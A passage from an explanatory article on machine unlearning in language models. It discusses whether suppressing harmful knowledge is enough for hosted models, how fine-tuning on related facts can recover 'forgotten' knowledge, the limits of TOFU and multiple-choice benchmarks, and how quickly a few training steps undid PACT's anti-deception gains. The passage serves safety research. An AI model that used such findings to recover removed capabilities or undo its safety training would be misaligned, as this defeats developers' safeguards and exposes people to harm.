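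Both methods require changes to the model's structure and training, so they don't help a developer who already has an ordinary model and wants to make it safe to release.

### When suppression is enough

The findings about neurons matter less for a hosted model, because a user who can only send text can't reset neurons or subtract a direction from the model's internal state. If harmful answers stay improbable under realistic attacks, unlearning has prevented harm even though the knowledge remains. The finding that changing the question can recover knowledge is more relevant to such a model, and the best evidence on that comes from attacks that seek harmful answers. Safe Unlearning held up well against many of these attacks.

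Removing the knowledge behind harmful answers would also conflict with one aim of safety training, since developers usually want the model to keep answering harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1 could still answer nearly all such questions, which is possible only because much of the knowledge is still there.

Recovery tests can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out that some give the model substantial new information, so it may relearn the material instead of remembering it. Results also vary considerably between tasks. Some experiments avoid the first problem. Yoon and colleagues trained on sentences without the forgotten names. 凤凰网 recounts a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which training on some of the forgotten facts restored accuracy on others to 88% of its original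 level, although nobody could have inferred the second group from the first.

Fictional biographies and quiz questions are imperfect substitutes for harmful behaviour. A TOFU model learns about its fictional authors in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, and may store those facts differently from knowledge gained over months of training on ordinary text. Ranking the right answer first among four is also much easier than writing accurate instructions without help, so a model could answer most multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly and still be of little use to an attacker.

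Results on behaviour itself are mixed. A few training steps undid most of PACT's gains against deception, but most of the refusals FDCU taught survived further training on part of the forget set.
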